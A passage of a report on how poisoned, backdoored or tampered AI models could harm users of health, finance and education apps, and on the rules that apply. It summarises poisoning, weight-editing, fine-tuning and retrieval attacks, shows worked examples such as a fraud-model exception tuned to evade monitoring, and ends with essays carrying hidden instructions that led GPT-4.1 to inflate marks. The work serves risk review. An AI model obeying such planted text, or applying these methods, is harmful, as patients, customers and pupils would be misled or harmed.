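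A backdoor could even raise the app's measured accuracy. Suppose the trigger is an object that appears in one photograph in nine, such as a ruler beside the mole, and the backdoor makes the app answer "benign" whenever it appears. Detection falls from 90% to 80%, as before, but the backdoor also removes 110 of the app's 990 false alarms. The app now gives 9,100 correct answers, so its accuracy rises from 90% to 91% even though it misses ten more cancers.

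A supplier should therefore report the detection rate separately, along with the number of confirmed melanomas it is based on. If a test includes only 20 melanomas, an uncompromised app with a true detection rate of 90% will find 16 or fewer of them about 13% of the time, so a result of 80% is weak evidence that anything has changed.

Collecting enough cases after release is slow. At this rate of melanoma, 2,000 people would have to use the app to produce 20 cases, and the developer would need to learn each person's diagnosis. Missed cases are the hardest to count because people who receive a "benign" answer may never have a biopsy.

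The calculation gives the number of additional missed cancers, not the number of people harmed. Some of the ten people might see a doctor anyway or notice the mole changing. Others might wait because the app had reassured them.

### Experiments on medical language models

Researchers have manipulated medical language models by altering their training data, their weights or the documents they retrieve. Some of the experiments below used commercial models or real patients' records, but none tested a health app that patients use or measured harm to a patient.

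**Poisoned training text.** *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber and colleagues, 2025) simulated an attack on The Pile, a public collection of text for training language models. The attack replaced 0.001% of the training tokens (words or parts of words) with medical misinformation. Models trained on the altered text were more likely to make harmful medical errors but matched clean models on the usual medical benchmarks.

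One token in 100,000 amounts to a million tokens, or several long books, in a collection of 100 billion. An attacker would have to get all of this text into the collection, which is much harder when developers choose their sources carefully.

Das, Tariq and colleagues (2024) ran an earlier, smaller experiment on treatment advice, described in *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks*. They used BioGPT, a small biomedical language model, including a version they had trained further on 65,000 anonymised notes about breast cancer patients. One aim was to make the model recommend mesna for pain instead of Tylenol. Mesna protects the bladder during some kinds of chemotherapy and isn't a painkiller.

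Das and colleagues found that models trained on poisoned examples mentioned the attacker's chosen terms far more often than clean models did, and automatic measures of writing quality didn't distinguish the two. When the researchers edited the weights directly instead, the answers were less coherent. The test used only 44 hand-written questions and answers, which the researchers expanded with synonyms, so it is better evidence that the attack can work than of how often it would succeed.

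**False facts in the weights.** Later work suggested that editing a model's weights directly is more dangerous than it had seemed. Some layers of a language model work a little like a lookup table. Such a layer multiplies numbers representing the subject of a question by its weights to produce numbers representing the answer.

In a very simplified layer with two weights, (4, 1), the input (1, 0) might stand for the maximum daily dose of acetaminophen (paracetamol), and (0, 1) for that of another drug:

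- Acetaminophen: 4×1 + 1×0 = 4 grams, which is correct for adults.
- The other drug: 4×0 + 1×1 = 1 gram.

If an attacker changes the weights to (8, 1), the first answer becomes 8 grams, a dose that could seriously damage the liver. The second answer is still 1 gram, so a test of only the second drug would miss the change. Real layers handle thousands of numbers at once, and the facts stored in them overlap, so the attacker calculates a change that produces the false answer while affecting other answers as little as possible.

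In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) used this method to insert false medical facts into a model by changing about 1.1% of its weights, all in one layer. Across 1,025 test cases, the model became much more likely to produce the false statement and less likely to produce the true one, even when the researchers reworded the question. The model's general ability to predict text didn't change.

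In another test, Han and colleagues inserted 1,048 false statements related to questions from the US medical licensing exam into a version of Meta's Llama 3. In 36.0% of cases, the altered model gave a different answer from the original model. Some of the original model's answers may already have been wrong, so the share that became wrong may be lower.

The researchers expect hospitals to prefer openly available models that they can run on their own computers, because this keeps patients' data private. That makes a public download site a plausible route for the attack. A hospital could detect such an edit by comparing its file with the original publisher's.

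**Harmful fine-tuning.** Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, fine-tuned several models on notes about real hospital patients. For each model, they made one version with ordinary answers and another with answers that discouraged vaccination, recommended dangerous drug combinations or suggested unnecessary scans. They then tested the models on about 200 patient notes:

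| Model | Recommended a vaccine: clean, poisoned | Recommended a dangerous drug combination: clean, poisoned | Recommended a CT scan: clean, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 99.5%, 2.5% | 1.0%, 77.1% | 58.2%, 88.6% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5%, 20.4% | 0.5%, 60.2% | 75.0%, 92.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100%, 12.9% | 5.5%, 94.5% | 73.6%, 97.0% |

A clinician would have the best chance of stopping the unnecessary scans, because somebody has to order them. A pharmacist might notice a dangerous combination if the patient gets both drugs from the same pharmacy. If an app discourages a patient from getting a vaccine, nobody has to approve anything, so it could easily go unnoticed.

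These models needed no trigger and gave harmful advice about most patients. A tester who asked each one about a handful of patients would soon see the problem if the questions covered the affected subject. General medical benchmarks were much less useful. The GPT-4o model that recommended dangerous combinations scored 61.2% on one of them, compared with 67.7% for its clean counterpart. But a clean model fine-tuned for a different task scored 61.6%, so someone who had only the poisoned model would have little reason to suspect it from its score.

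The attack became stronger as the share of poisoned examples rose, and Yang, Jin and colleagues conclude that it needs a substantial number of them. Malicious instructions had much the same effect without any training. With them, GPT-4 recommended a vaccine for 4.0% of patients instead of 100%, and a dangerous drug combination for 80.6% instead of 0.5%. A developer who protects the model file but lets many employees edit the instructions is still vulnerable to this easier attack.

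**Poisoned reference documents.** Some medical systems look up similar cases before they answer a question about an X-ray or tissue sample. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, added 40 false cases to the reference collection, always less than 1% of the total. They altered each image imperceptibly so the system would retrieve it often. They also changed the accompanying report in ways a doctor might find plausible, for example replacing an immediate CT scan with a follow-up in six months. Obvious errors work less well because the model tends to correct them from its own medical knowledge.

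The researchers tested five models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5, on five collections of chest X-rays and tissue images. Performance fell by 8.78% on average. This average includes questions for which the system didn't retrieve a false case, so it understates the effect on patients for whom it did.

The results for GPT-5 on yes-or-no questions about one set of X-rays show the difference. The researchers published scores on a scale where guessing gives zero, and these figures convert them to ordinary accuracy:

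- With clean reference cases, GPT-5 answered about 87% of the questions correctly.
- After the poisoning, it answered about 83% correctly.
- On the questions for which it retrieved a false case, it answered 75% correctly.
- With no reference cases at all, it answered about 81% correctly.

A false case may therefore be worse than no case, although the questions that attracted false cases may also have been harder than average.

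The attacker must be able to add entries to the reference collection and know roughly what it contains, but doesn't need access to the model or knowledge of the patients' questions. A hospital that adds only its own verified cases is much less exposed than a service that accepts cases from outside.

### US cybersecurity rules for medical devices

US law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, with some exceptions. An ordinary phone app can be a medical device if its developer says it detects melanoma. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates these products.

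A company can take three main routes to the market. In a 510(k) submission, it shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A De Novo request is for a new type of device with low or moderate risk. Premarket approval is for the highest-risk devices.

Section 524B of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, titled *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices* in the U.S. Code, applies to all three. It covers any "cyber device", which the text on FindLaw, a legal reference site, defines as a device that includes software, can connect to the internet and has features that could be vulnerable to cybersecurity threats. Most phone apps that need an FDA submission would probably meet this definition.

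FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* summarises what the company must do:

- Have a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after the device goes on sale, including a way for outsiders to report them.
- Maintain processes that give reasonable assurance of the device's cybersecurity, and provide updates and patches.
- Provide a software bill of materials, which is a list of the commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf software in the device.

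These duties are broad enough to cover someone replacing a model file, but the law doesn't mention machine-learning models or training data. A company could list the software that runs its model without saying where the model came from. The reviewer should ask whether the list includes the model, its version and any public model the developer started from.

FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) explains how companies can meet these duties. This final guidance replaced a June 2025 version, with few changes in substance. FDA issued it under a procedure for minor or technical changes, according to DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026). NSF's *FDA updates cybersecurity guidance* describes the main change as tying cybersecurity more closely to a company's quality management, with no new technical obligations.

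The guidance includes recommendations on the integrity of code, data and execution in an appendix on security controls. A model file is data that determines what information the device gives a patient, so a company that cites this guidance should be able to explain how its integrity controls apply to that file.

FDA's cybersecurity recommendations aren't binding, according to Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026). They also apply to devices that don't need a submission, according to the text reproduced in Innolitics' *2026 cybersecurity guidance*, but section 524B requires information only from companies that make a submission. The developer of an exempt device therefore doesn't have to send FDA any of this evidence before launch.

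### FDA's draft guidance on AI devices

FDA's draft *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025) deals with altered models more directly. It names data poisoning as a risk to medical diagnosis and warns that attackers could plant backdoors during training or exploit biases in a model that the company obtained elsewhere.

The draft recommends that companies cover these risks in their threat assessments and explain why their security tests are adequate. It asks for at least fuzz testing, which feeds the device malformed inputs to see whether it fails, and penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into the system. These tests could expose weaknesses that would let someone replace a model, but they are unlikely to reveal a backdoor already in it, because a photograph containing the backdoor's trigger is a valid input. However, some methods for detecting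 backdoors are designed for medical images.

FDA also recommends monitoring a model's performance after release, but the causes of change it discusses are mostly innocent, such as a shift in the patient population or in the incoming data. It generally doesn't require a monitoring plan for a 510(k) device, though it may require one for a new type of device or as a condition of premarket approval. A mole app could therefore reach the market through the 510(k) route without FDA seeing how the developer would notice a fall in melanoma detection.

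FDA also says it generally doesn't assess compliance with its quality-system rules when it reviews a 510(k) submission. A clearance is therefore weak evidence that the company follows its procedures for controlling changes to its model. The reviewer should ask for records of recent model updates, including who approved each one and which file they tested.

FDA doesn't appear to have finalised the draft yet. The draft was on the agency's lower-priority list for the 2026 fiscal year, and in October 2026 the agency moved it to the top-priority list for the following twelve months (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). Until FDA finalises it, a supplier can use the draft as a checklist but can't present it as a requirement that its product has met. Even the final version will contain recommendations, and companies will be able to use other methods that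 satisfy the law.

FDA is at an earlier stage with generative AI, which includes the language models that give health advice. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper asking for comments on how to assess and monitor devices that use this technology (FDA, 2026). The paper is neither draft nor final guidance, as Katten's *FDA seeks public feedback on regulatory approach* explains. According to *GenAI*, from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS), the paper had drawn more than 500 comments.

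The paper proposes judging a device's risk by how independently it acts and how severe the harm would be if someone relied on a wrong output, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA seeks public feedback on regulatory approach for generative AI-enabled medical devices* (2026). A chatbot that tells a patient how many tablets to take would rank high on both. A model that drafts the same advice for a doctor to edit would rank lower on independence, at least if the doctor has time to check it. Both criteria are useful to a reviewer too, but neither measures how easily someone could alter the model.

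### Health apps outside device review

Some health apps are not subject to this review. Section 520(o) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act excludes software from the definition of a medical device if it encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. A step counter or a meditation app would normally fall under this exclusion.

In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on low-risk wellness products. The guidance now covers some wearables that estimate measurements such as blood pressure without piercing the skin, if the maker offers the results only for general wellness and meets certain other conditions. This exemption from medical-device rules depends on the maker's intended use, but users may rely on the product in other ways. If an altered model kept reporting normal blood pressure, a user with hypertension might stop taking their medication.

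The same section excludes some software that supports clinicians' decisions. To qualify, the software must meet all of these conditions:

- It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals from a diagnostic test or sensor.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or a treatment guideline.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional, not directly to a patient.
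- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

FDA also revised its guidance on this exclusion in January 2026. It no longer intends to enforce the device requirements for software that gives a single recommendation, as long as only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This could let more language models for doctors avoid review.

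A mole checker or eye-screening app doesn't qualify as decision support because it analyses medical images. A chatbot that advises patients about their treatment doesn't qualify either. But a general-purpose chatbot may answer the same treatment questions without device review if its maker doesn't offer it for medical use.

The last condition for decision support is a reasonable safeguard against ordinary mistakes, since a doctor who can see the reasons for a recommendation can disagree with them. It is less reliable when someone has poisoned the reference documents, because the doctor may check the cited source and find a plausible report that supports the wrong recommendation. A developer who relies on this exclusion should therefore be able to say who can edit the documents and how a doctor can trace each one to its original publisher.

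RAPS's *FDA finalizes guidance on prescription drug apps* reports that FDA has completed guidance on how drug companies can develop, distribute and label apps that accompany a prescription drug, including dose reminders and symptom trackers. A dose reminder that avoids device review may still have to follow FDA's policy on drug labelling, which could affect what the app tells patients. However, correct labelling isn't evidence that the app would detect an altered model.

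### The EU Medical Device Regulation

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, adopted in 2017, whether software counts as a medical device also depends on what its maker intends it to do. Software for lifestyle and well-being doesn't count, so many fitness apps fall outside the rules in both places.

The EU regulates decision support more strictly than the US. Under Rule 11 of the EU regulation, as adopted in 2017, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in at least class IIa, the second-lowest of four risk classes. It is in class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, and in class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. From class IIa upwards, a notified body, which is an independent organisation, must assess the manufacturer before the product goes on sale. The regulation has no general exception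 for software whose reasoning a doctor can review, so a tool that avoids FDA review may still need a certificate in the EU.

Manufacturers must develop software according to the state of the art, taking information security into account. They must also specify the minimum security measures needed to run it, including protection against unauthorised access. These requirements cover, at least in general terms, someone replacing a model file. But the regulation, like section 524B, doesn't mention data poisoning or backdoors. The EU AI Act adds separate duties for some medical AI.

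Manufacturers that sell in both the US and the EU can reuse much of their evidence. NSF says FDA's 2026 guidance is closer to ISO 13485, the international standard for quality management of medical devices, and that companies already using the standard benefit from closer alignment with EU expectations. An ISO 13485 certificate covers a company's management system and doesn't certify any particular model, so a supplier that offers one should also be able to produce its procedure for approving new model files.

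## Finance apps: possible harm and banking rules

Many financial errors are easier to repair than a missed melanoma, because a bank can sometimes refund a customer who lost money through a model's wrong answer. How easy the error is to repair depends on what the model is used to decide.

| What the model does | What an altered model could cause | Who loses money first | Whether a later check can reverse it |
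|---|---|---|---|
| Reads cards and documents | A payment to the wrong account; a loan based on a misread payslip | The payer or the lender | Yes, if someone checks the details before the money moves |
| Flags fraud | Fraudulent payments pass, or the bank blocks genuine ones | The account holder, until the bank refunds them | A refund repays the customer, but the bank may never recover the money |
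| Scores credit | Loans to people who can't repay; refusals of people who can | The lender, or the applicant who has to borrow elsewhere at a higher price | A person can review a refusal, but a lender can't easily call back a loan |
| Advises customers | An unsuitable investment; a missed deadline | The customer | Only through a complaint, which may take months |
| Acts for customers | Transfers or trades that the customer didn't want | The customer | Limits and delays can stop a payment, but an instant transfer is hard to recall |

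Models that read cards and documents are usually the least dangerous, because the app can show the customer what it has read. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have also had to tell a payer whether the payee's name matches the account number, which would expose many misread numbers. Face checks in bank apps create a different risk because they control who gets into the account.

Models that act for customers need the tightest limits. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, makes this point in a framework for its examiners. It notes that a simple agent that can start transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts (OCC, 2026).

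### A banknote reader for blind users

The altered cash reader app identified a marked 20-euro note as 500 Hungarian forints, which is worth less than two euros. The published evidence is a pair of screenshots, and Li and colleagues list the app with only 100 or more downloads.

Someone shopping in a euro country would probably be suspicious if the app identified a note as forints, so a cheat would do better to choose another euro value. For example, a dishonest trader could hand over a marked 5-euro note as change, and the altered app would identify it as a 20. The customer would lose 15 euros and couldn't ask a bank for a refund because the change was in cash.

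The trader controls the trigger in this case, but somebody must first get the altered app onto the customer's phone. Euro notes also differ in size, so a customer who knows them by touch can check the app's answer. The attack is therefore unlikely to yield much money, although the people it would affect have fewer ways than most to notice a wrong answer.

### A planted exception in a fraud model

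An altered fraud model could cost far more. Suppose a bank's customers face 1,000 fraudulent payments a day, averaging 500 euros each, and the bank's model normally stops 80% of them. Someone then alters the model to approve any payment with a certain feature, such as particular wording in the reference field. If 50 of the 1,000 payments have that feature, about 40 more get through each day, since the model would have missed about 10 of the 50 anyway.

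| Each day | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent payments stopped | 800 | 760 |
| Fraudulent payments that pass | 200 | 240 |
| Money stolen | 100,000 euros | 120,000 euros |

The additional loss is 40 × 500 = 20,000 euros a day, or 600,000 euros in a 30-day month. The loss could grow, because criminals who know about the exception would send more payments through it.

The bank might notice. If the payments are independent, the number that an unaltered model stops typically varies by about 13 from day to day, so a lasting fall of 40 would stand out. But the bank learns about most missed frauds only when customers report them, which may take weeks. An attacker could also use fewer, larger payments. Four extra payments of 5,000 euros would cost the same 20,000 euros, and a fall of four is well within the normal variation.

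Sorting the missed frauds by what they have in common would help. The overall detection rate falls only from 80% to 76%, but among payments with the planted feature it falls from 80% to zero. A reviewer should ask whether the bank looks for groups of missed frauds that share a feature, and whether it measures missed fraud by value as well as by number.

### Who bears the loss

Under payment law, who bears the loss depends mainly on whether the customer authorised the payment. Why the fraud model missed the payment makes little difference to the customer's rights. This helps customers, who would have no way to prove that someone had altered the model.

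In the EU, the second Payment Services Directive requires the customer's bank to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, unless it has reason to suspect the customer of fraud. The customer may have to cover up to 50 euros of the loss if a criminal used a lost, stolen or misappropriated card or login, and all of it if the customer was grossly negligent. If all 40 payments were unauthorised and no customer was grossly negligent, customers would cover at most 2,000 of the 20,000 euros. The bank would cover the rest, unless it could recover the money or pass the cost to a merchant or a software vendor.

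A fraud model can also affect how losses are divided between the bank and the customer. EU rules let banks skip the usual two-part login for some online payments of up to 500 euros if their fraud analysis rates the risk as low. When a bank doesn't require that login, the customer bears none of the loss unless they acted fraudulently. An altered model that wrongly rates payments as safe could therefore let fraudulent payments skip the login and leave the bank with the whole loss.

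In the US, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act protects consumers' bank accounts. A customer who reports a stolen card or login within two business days of learning about it loses at most 50 dollars. A customer who waits longer can lose up to 500 dollars. If the customer doesn't report an unauthorized payment within 60 days of receiving the statement that shows it, there is no fixed limit on losses from later thefts that a timely report would have prevented. Credit cards have a separate limit of 50 dollars. Business accounts follow other rules, and the company may bear more of the loss.

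Customers are much worse off if a criminal tricks them into sending the money themselves, because neither the EU directive nor the US act gives them a general right to a refund for payments they authorised. In November 2025, EU negotiators provisionally agreed on a regulation that would make banks refund customers deceived by someone posing as the bank. Until such rules apply, an exception that lets scam payments through would mostly harm customers, and the bank would have less financial reason to look for it.

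### Experiments on fraud models

Researchers have poisoned fraud-detection models trained on real financial data. The attacks require different kinds of access, and some need only the ability to make payments.

Banks retrain their fraud models regularly, as Ventura (2022), in *Improving Poisoning Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, explains, and a criminal can exploit this:

1. The criminal makes fraudulent payments that resemble the victim's usual spending.
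2. The model approves them, and nobody reports them.
3. At the next retraining, the bank includes them as examples of legitimate payments.
4. The new model is more tolerant of similar payments, and the criminal steals more.

Paladini, Monti and colleagues (2023), in *Fraud Detection Under Siege*, tested attacks of this type on several detection systems, using data from two real banks. They varied the attacker's knowledge and behaviour, and found that the attack worked even with minimal knowledge of the system. They also trained a model to recognise evasive payments before an attack began, which in the best case reduced the stolen amount by 100%.

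The attack depends heavily on the second step. If victims report the payments before the bank retrains, the bank can label them as fraud, which makes them useful training examples. Small thefts from accounts that people seldom check are the most likely to stay in the data labelled as legitimate. A reviewer should ask how long the bank waits before it treats an unreported payment as genuine.

*When AI Meets Wall Street*, a 2026 survey of trustworthy AI in finance, describes a cruder method. In one experiment on insurance claims, researchers flipped 5% of the labels in the training data at random, and the model's fraud detection rate fell from 88% to 47%. The survey also reports experiments in which flipping 10% of samples increased losses by more than 130%.

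Random flipping requires no knowledge of the model, but the attacker must be able to change the insurer's records, so is probably an employee or an intruder. An insurer that tested the new model on claims with reliable labels would be very unlikely to miss such a large fall. The result is more worrying for a company that tests its model on the same corrupted records, because many of the "correct" answers would also be wrong.

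A backdoor can be hard to notice. *Hiding Backdoors within Event Sequence Data via Poisoning Attacks* (2023) covers models that analyse a series of events, such as a customer's card transactions. Its methods either change the model's weights or give the model more than one output branch. In the experiments, these backdoors were better concealed than ones made with an alternative training method. Transaction data suits a backdoor because customers can create the trigger themselves by making certain purchases. But these methods work only if someone can alter the bank's own model.

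*Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023) argues that poisoning a working fraud model is very difficult, because outsiders can't reach the training data and a few false transactions would have little influence among so many. This is convincing for attacks that change labels or weights, but less so for attacks through retraining, because anyone with an account can add a transaction. A small percentage of false transactions isn't necessarily harmless either. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents mattered more than their share of a language model's training data, although nobody has shown that this also holds for fraud models.

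Many AI-related incidents at banks don't involve a compromised model. Criminals can use an unaltered chatbot to write convincing scam messages or clone a relative's voice. Customers may give an AI agent their login details without the bank's approval, and the agent may make a payment they didn't want. News reports of such cases in 2026 are evidence of fraud and poor access control, but they don't show that anyone altered a model.

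### Experiments on credit models

Credit models learn from past loans, so someone can influence them by borrowing and repaying. *POTs* (2018) describes a simulation based on 1,000 German loan applications, 70% of which ended in repayment. The researchers added applications to the training data, which gradually changed how the model judged a particular loan purpose. They wanted to help a group of applicants whom the model treated unfairly, but a dishonest broker could use the same method.

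The simulated lender used logistic regression, which adds up the evidence in an application to give a number, z, and converts it into a probability of repayment:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose an application has z = 0.2. Then p = 0.55, and a lender that requires p to be at least 0.7 refuses it. If the poisoned examples raise the weight for that loan purpose by 0.8, z becomes 1.0 and p becomes 0.73, so the lender approves the same application. The change affects everyone who gives that purpose, so the lender might notice an unexplained rise in approvals. At a bank with millions of past loans, the attacker would need many more applications to have the same effect, and each would have to look like a real loan.

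The risk extends beyond approvals to predicted quantities such as interest rates. In *Manipulating Machine Learning*, Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018) report what they call the first systematic study of poisoning against linear regression, which predicts such quantities. One of their three datasets concerned loans. A fast version of their attack required only limited knowledge of the training process, although the attacker still had to insert data. They also developed a defence that they found highly resistant to all the attacks.

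A backdoor in a credit model could favour only the applicants who know about it. *CatBack* (2025) describes backdoors in models that use tables of data, where the trigger is a pattern in the values. The attack assumes that poisoned examples make up a small share of the training data and that accuracy on ordinary records barely changes. Loan applicants control much of the input because they fill in the form themselves, whereas Huang and colleagues doubt that attackers of phone models usually have such control. A lender could make a trigger harder to use by getting important values, such as income, from an independent source.

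Applicants can also deceive an intact model. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026) tested crafted inputs against a model for loans between individuals. The strongest attack reduced the share of defaults the model predicted from 75.8% to 60.2%. The published figures imply about 12,300 defaults in the test, so the model missed roughly 1,900 more of them. Training on one type of crafted input made the model much more resistant, but it then predicted only 68.8% of defaults on ordinary applications. Its overall accuracy on those applications rose from 82.6% to 84.6%, so a lender that looked only at accuracy would think the model had improved.

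### US guidance on model risk

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7, their 2011 guidance on how banks should manage models, with SR 26-2. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew the agency's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It may also matter to a smaller bank that uses many complex models or does unusual business. The consultancy CRA (2026) gives the example of a bank that relies heavily on vendors' models to make credit decisions or detect money laundering.

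Many smaller banks also have state supervisors. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). In September 2026, the agencies' umbrella group published questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use when inspecting AI.

SR 26-2 isn't binding. According to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a bank won't face supervisory criticism merely for not following it. Regulators can still act if poor model management leads to legal violations or to unsafe or unsound practices. Because compliance is voluntary, a reviewer should ask any bank that says it "complies with SR 26-2" for the resulting test reports.

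The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, such as a chatbot that advises customers or an agent that pays their bills. Banks are supposed to decide for themselves what controls those systems need. The guidance does cover conventional fraud and credit models, including ones based on machine learning.

### What validation would detect

SR 26-2 doesn't mention data poisoning, backdoors or tampering. Its main safeguard is validation, which means checking whether a model performs as expected. Several parts of this work could expose an altered model, though none is designed to:

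- **Conceptual soundness.** Reviewers examine the model's design and the choice of data. They might notice an unexplained output branch or a data source that outsiders can edit.
- **Outcomes analysis.** The bank compares the model's answers with what actually happened. This could reveal the planted fraud exception, but only if the bank's thresholds are strict enough. If it investigates when detection falls below 75%, a fall to 76% won't prompt an investigation.
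- **Ongoing monitoring.** The bank checks whether the model still works as products, customers and markets change. Staff who expect such changes may blame them for a fall that an attacker caused.

Outcomes analysis works much less well for credit. A borrower may take a year or more to default, and the lender never finds out whether someone it refused would have repaid. If an altered model refused good applicants, there would be no bad loans to reveal the mistake.

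Banks normally validate a model before they first use it, although the guidance allows exceptions for urgent needs. The guidance doesn't specifically call for a check that the file in use is the one the bank validated.

Vendors' models are a further difficulty because the vendor may not share its code or training data. Under the guidance, the bank should still understand how the vendor developed the model and monitor its results. Banks may also give little attention to models they consider immaterial. A card reader in an app might be one of these, or might not count as a "model" at all, since the guidance defines a model as a complex method that produces quantitative estimates.

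### Generative AI and the promised request for information

When the agencies issued SR 26-2, they said they planned to publish a request for information "in the near future" about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. These requests seek comments from banks and the public and often come before new guidance. In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned, and the agencies don't appear to have issued it by early December 2026.

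The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026), a Reuters report from June, describes regulators questioning banks about data access, controls and outside vendors. The OCC's spring risk report listed data poisoning among the challenges of advanced AI, according to Goodwin's *OCC report signals AI governance guidance is on the horizon* (2026).

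On 4 November the OCC issued the examiners' framework, announced in its *Super Intelligence* (2026). The framework covers AI in general, which the government now calls "super intelligence" under a recent executive order. It is mainly for the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 leaves out, and its example uses include payments, fraud detection and credit decisions.

The framework comes closer to addressing altered models. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) says the framework's cybersecurity section covers the integrity of data and models, and treats an agent's permissions as something an attacker could exploit. The framework also suggests monitoring rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance, which could help expose a backdoor. It gives examiners good questions to ask, but it creates no enforceable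 requirements and doesn't oblige banks to run any particular test.

### DORA and Singapore's guidelines

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) is binding and has applied since January 2025 to banks, payment companies, insurers and most other financial firms. It covers their computer systems whatever technology they use, including chatbots and AI agents.

DORA requires firms to protect the integrity of their data and to record, test, approve and verify changes to their systems. At least once a year, firms must test the systems that support critical or important functions. The most important firms must also arrange realistic simulated attacks at least every three years. Firms must also report major incidents to their regulator and manage the risks from technology suppliers.

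These duties give a reviewer firmer grounds than SR 26-2 does for asking how a bank would notice a replaced fraud model, since a secret replacement is an unapproved change to a system. They are less useful against a backdoor planted during training, because the tests DORA lists, such as vulnerability scans and source code reviews, don't include searching a model for hidden behaviour. The EU AI Act deals with credit scoring separately.

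The Monetary Authority of Singapore published draft Guidelines on AI Risk Management for consultation in November 2025. The draft is more specific about AI than DORA. It is also broader than SR 26-2, because it applies to all financial institutions and includes generative AI and agents. It expects firms to keep an inventory of their AI, assess how much each use matters, and have controls for data, outside suppliers, testing, monitoring and changes throughout a model's life. Breaking such guidelines isn't an offence in Singapore, but the authority can consider a breach when it assesses a firm's risk.

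| Rules | Binding? | Generative AI and agents | What to ask the firm for |
|---|---|---|---|
| SR 26-2 | No | Excluded | The latest validation report and the thresholds that prompt an investigation |
| OCC examiners' framework | No | Included | The limits on what each agent can do, and how the bank monitors rare events |
| DORA | Yes | Included, like any other computer system | The record of the last model change, with its tests and approval |
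| Singapore's draft guidelines | No, but they can affect supervision | Included | The AI inventory and the assessment of each model's importance |

A firm that cites Singapore's guidelines should say whether it followed the draft or a later version. If its model runs inside a phone app, the firm should also explain whether its records cover the copies on customers' phones, because a bank may carefully control changes on its own servers but never recheck those copies.

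## Education apps: possible harm and school rules

A bank can refund a stolen payment, but a school can't easily give back a university place that went to someone else because of a wrong mark. Most education apps never decide anything so important. If an app misidentifies a beetle or gives poor advice about shading a drawing, the pupil can check a book or ask a teacher, and the mistake doesn't go on their record. The following uses matter more because they can affect a pupil's record or safety:

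| Use | What an altered model could cause | Who might notice | How to put it right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking | A mark that is too low or too high | The pupil, if it's too low; perhaps nobody, if it's too high | A person marks the work again |
| Exam supervision | A false accusation of cheating, or a missed cheat | The accused pupil; perhaps nobody, if the model misses a cheat | A person watches the recording |
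| Attendance | The school records an absent child as present | A teacher or parent who knows the child isn't there | The school corrects the register, but the child may already be in danger |
| Tutoring | A pupil learns something false or gets unsafe advice | A teacher or parent who reads the conversation | A teacher corrects the error, if the pupil hasn't yet acted on it |
| Content filtering | A child sees harmful material | The child, or an adult who sees the screen | The school blocks the material, but only after the child has seen it |

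An app store's "education" category is a poor guide to what kind of app something is. Most of the seven education apps that the DeepPayload researchers altered were low-stakes apps or demonstrations. Two other altered apps, an attendance checker and a parental control app with more than 500,000 downloads, were closer to the uses in the table, but both were in the "tools" category.

### A wrong mark that decides a place

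Suppose a course has 100 places and admits the applicants with the highest marks. If an altered model raises five applicants' marks enough to get them in, five others lose places they would have won. Re-marking the work of those five wouldn't help, because their own marks are correct. They would need to show that somebody else's mark was wrong, and they normally can't see anyone else's work.

A pupil whose mark is too low has a better chance of getting it corrected, because most public exams have an appeals process. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for Estonia's upper secondary essay exam, which people mark. In 2024 there were 96 appeals from 7,672 examinees, or about one for every 80, and 60% of the appeals raised the mark. Appeals can correct mistakes, but with so few of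 them, many wrong marks may go unchallenged.

An appeal is much less useful if the school runs the same model again, because an altered model would probably repeat its mistake. A reviewer should ask whether a person marks the appealed work without first seeing the model's mark.

### Instructions hidden in a pupil's answer

Several recent experiments on automated marking changed only the pupil's answer, not the model. In the simplest version, the pupil adds a sentence telling the model to give full marks.

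Karjus and colleagues added such a sentence to 100 essays by Estonian 9th-grade pupils and had GPT-4.1 mark them. The essays gained an average of 6.43 points out of 27. Every essay gained at least 2 points, and one gained 16. The marking system had no protection against this attack, so the result shows what could happen with a carelessly built product, not with every product.

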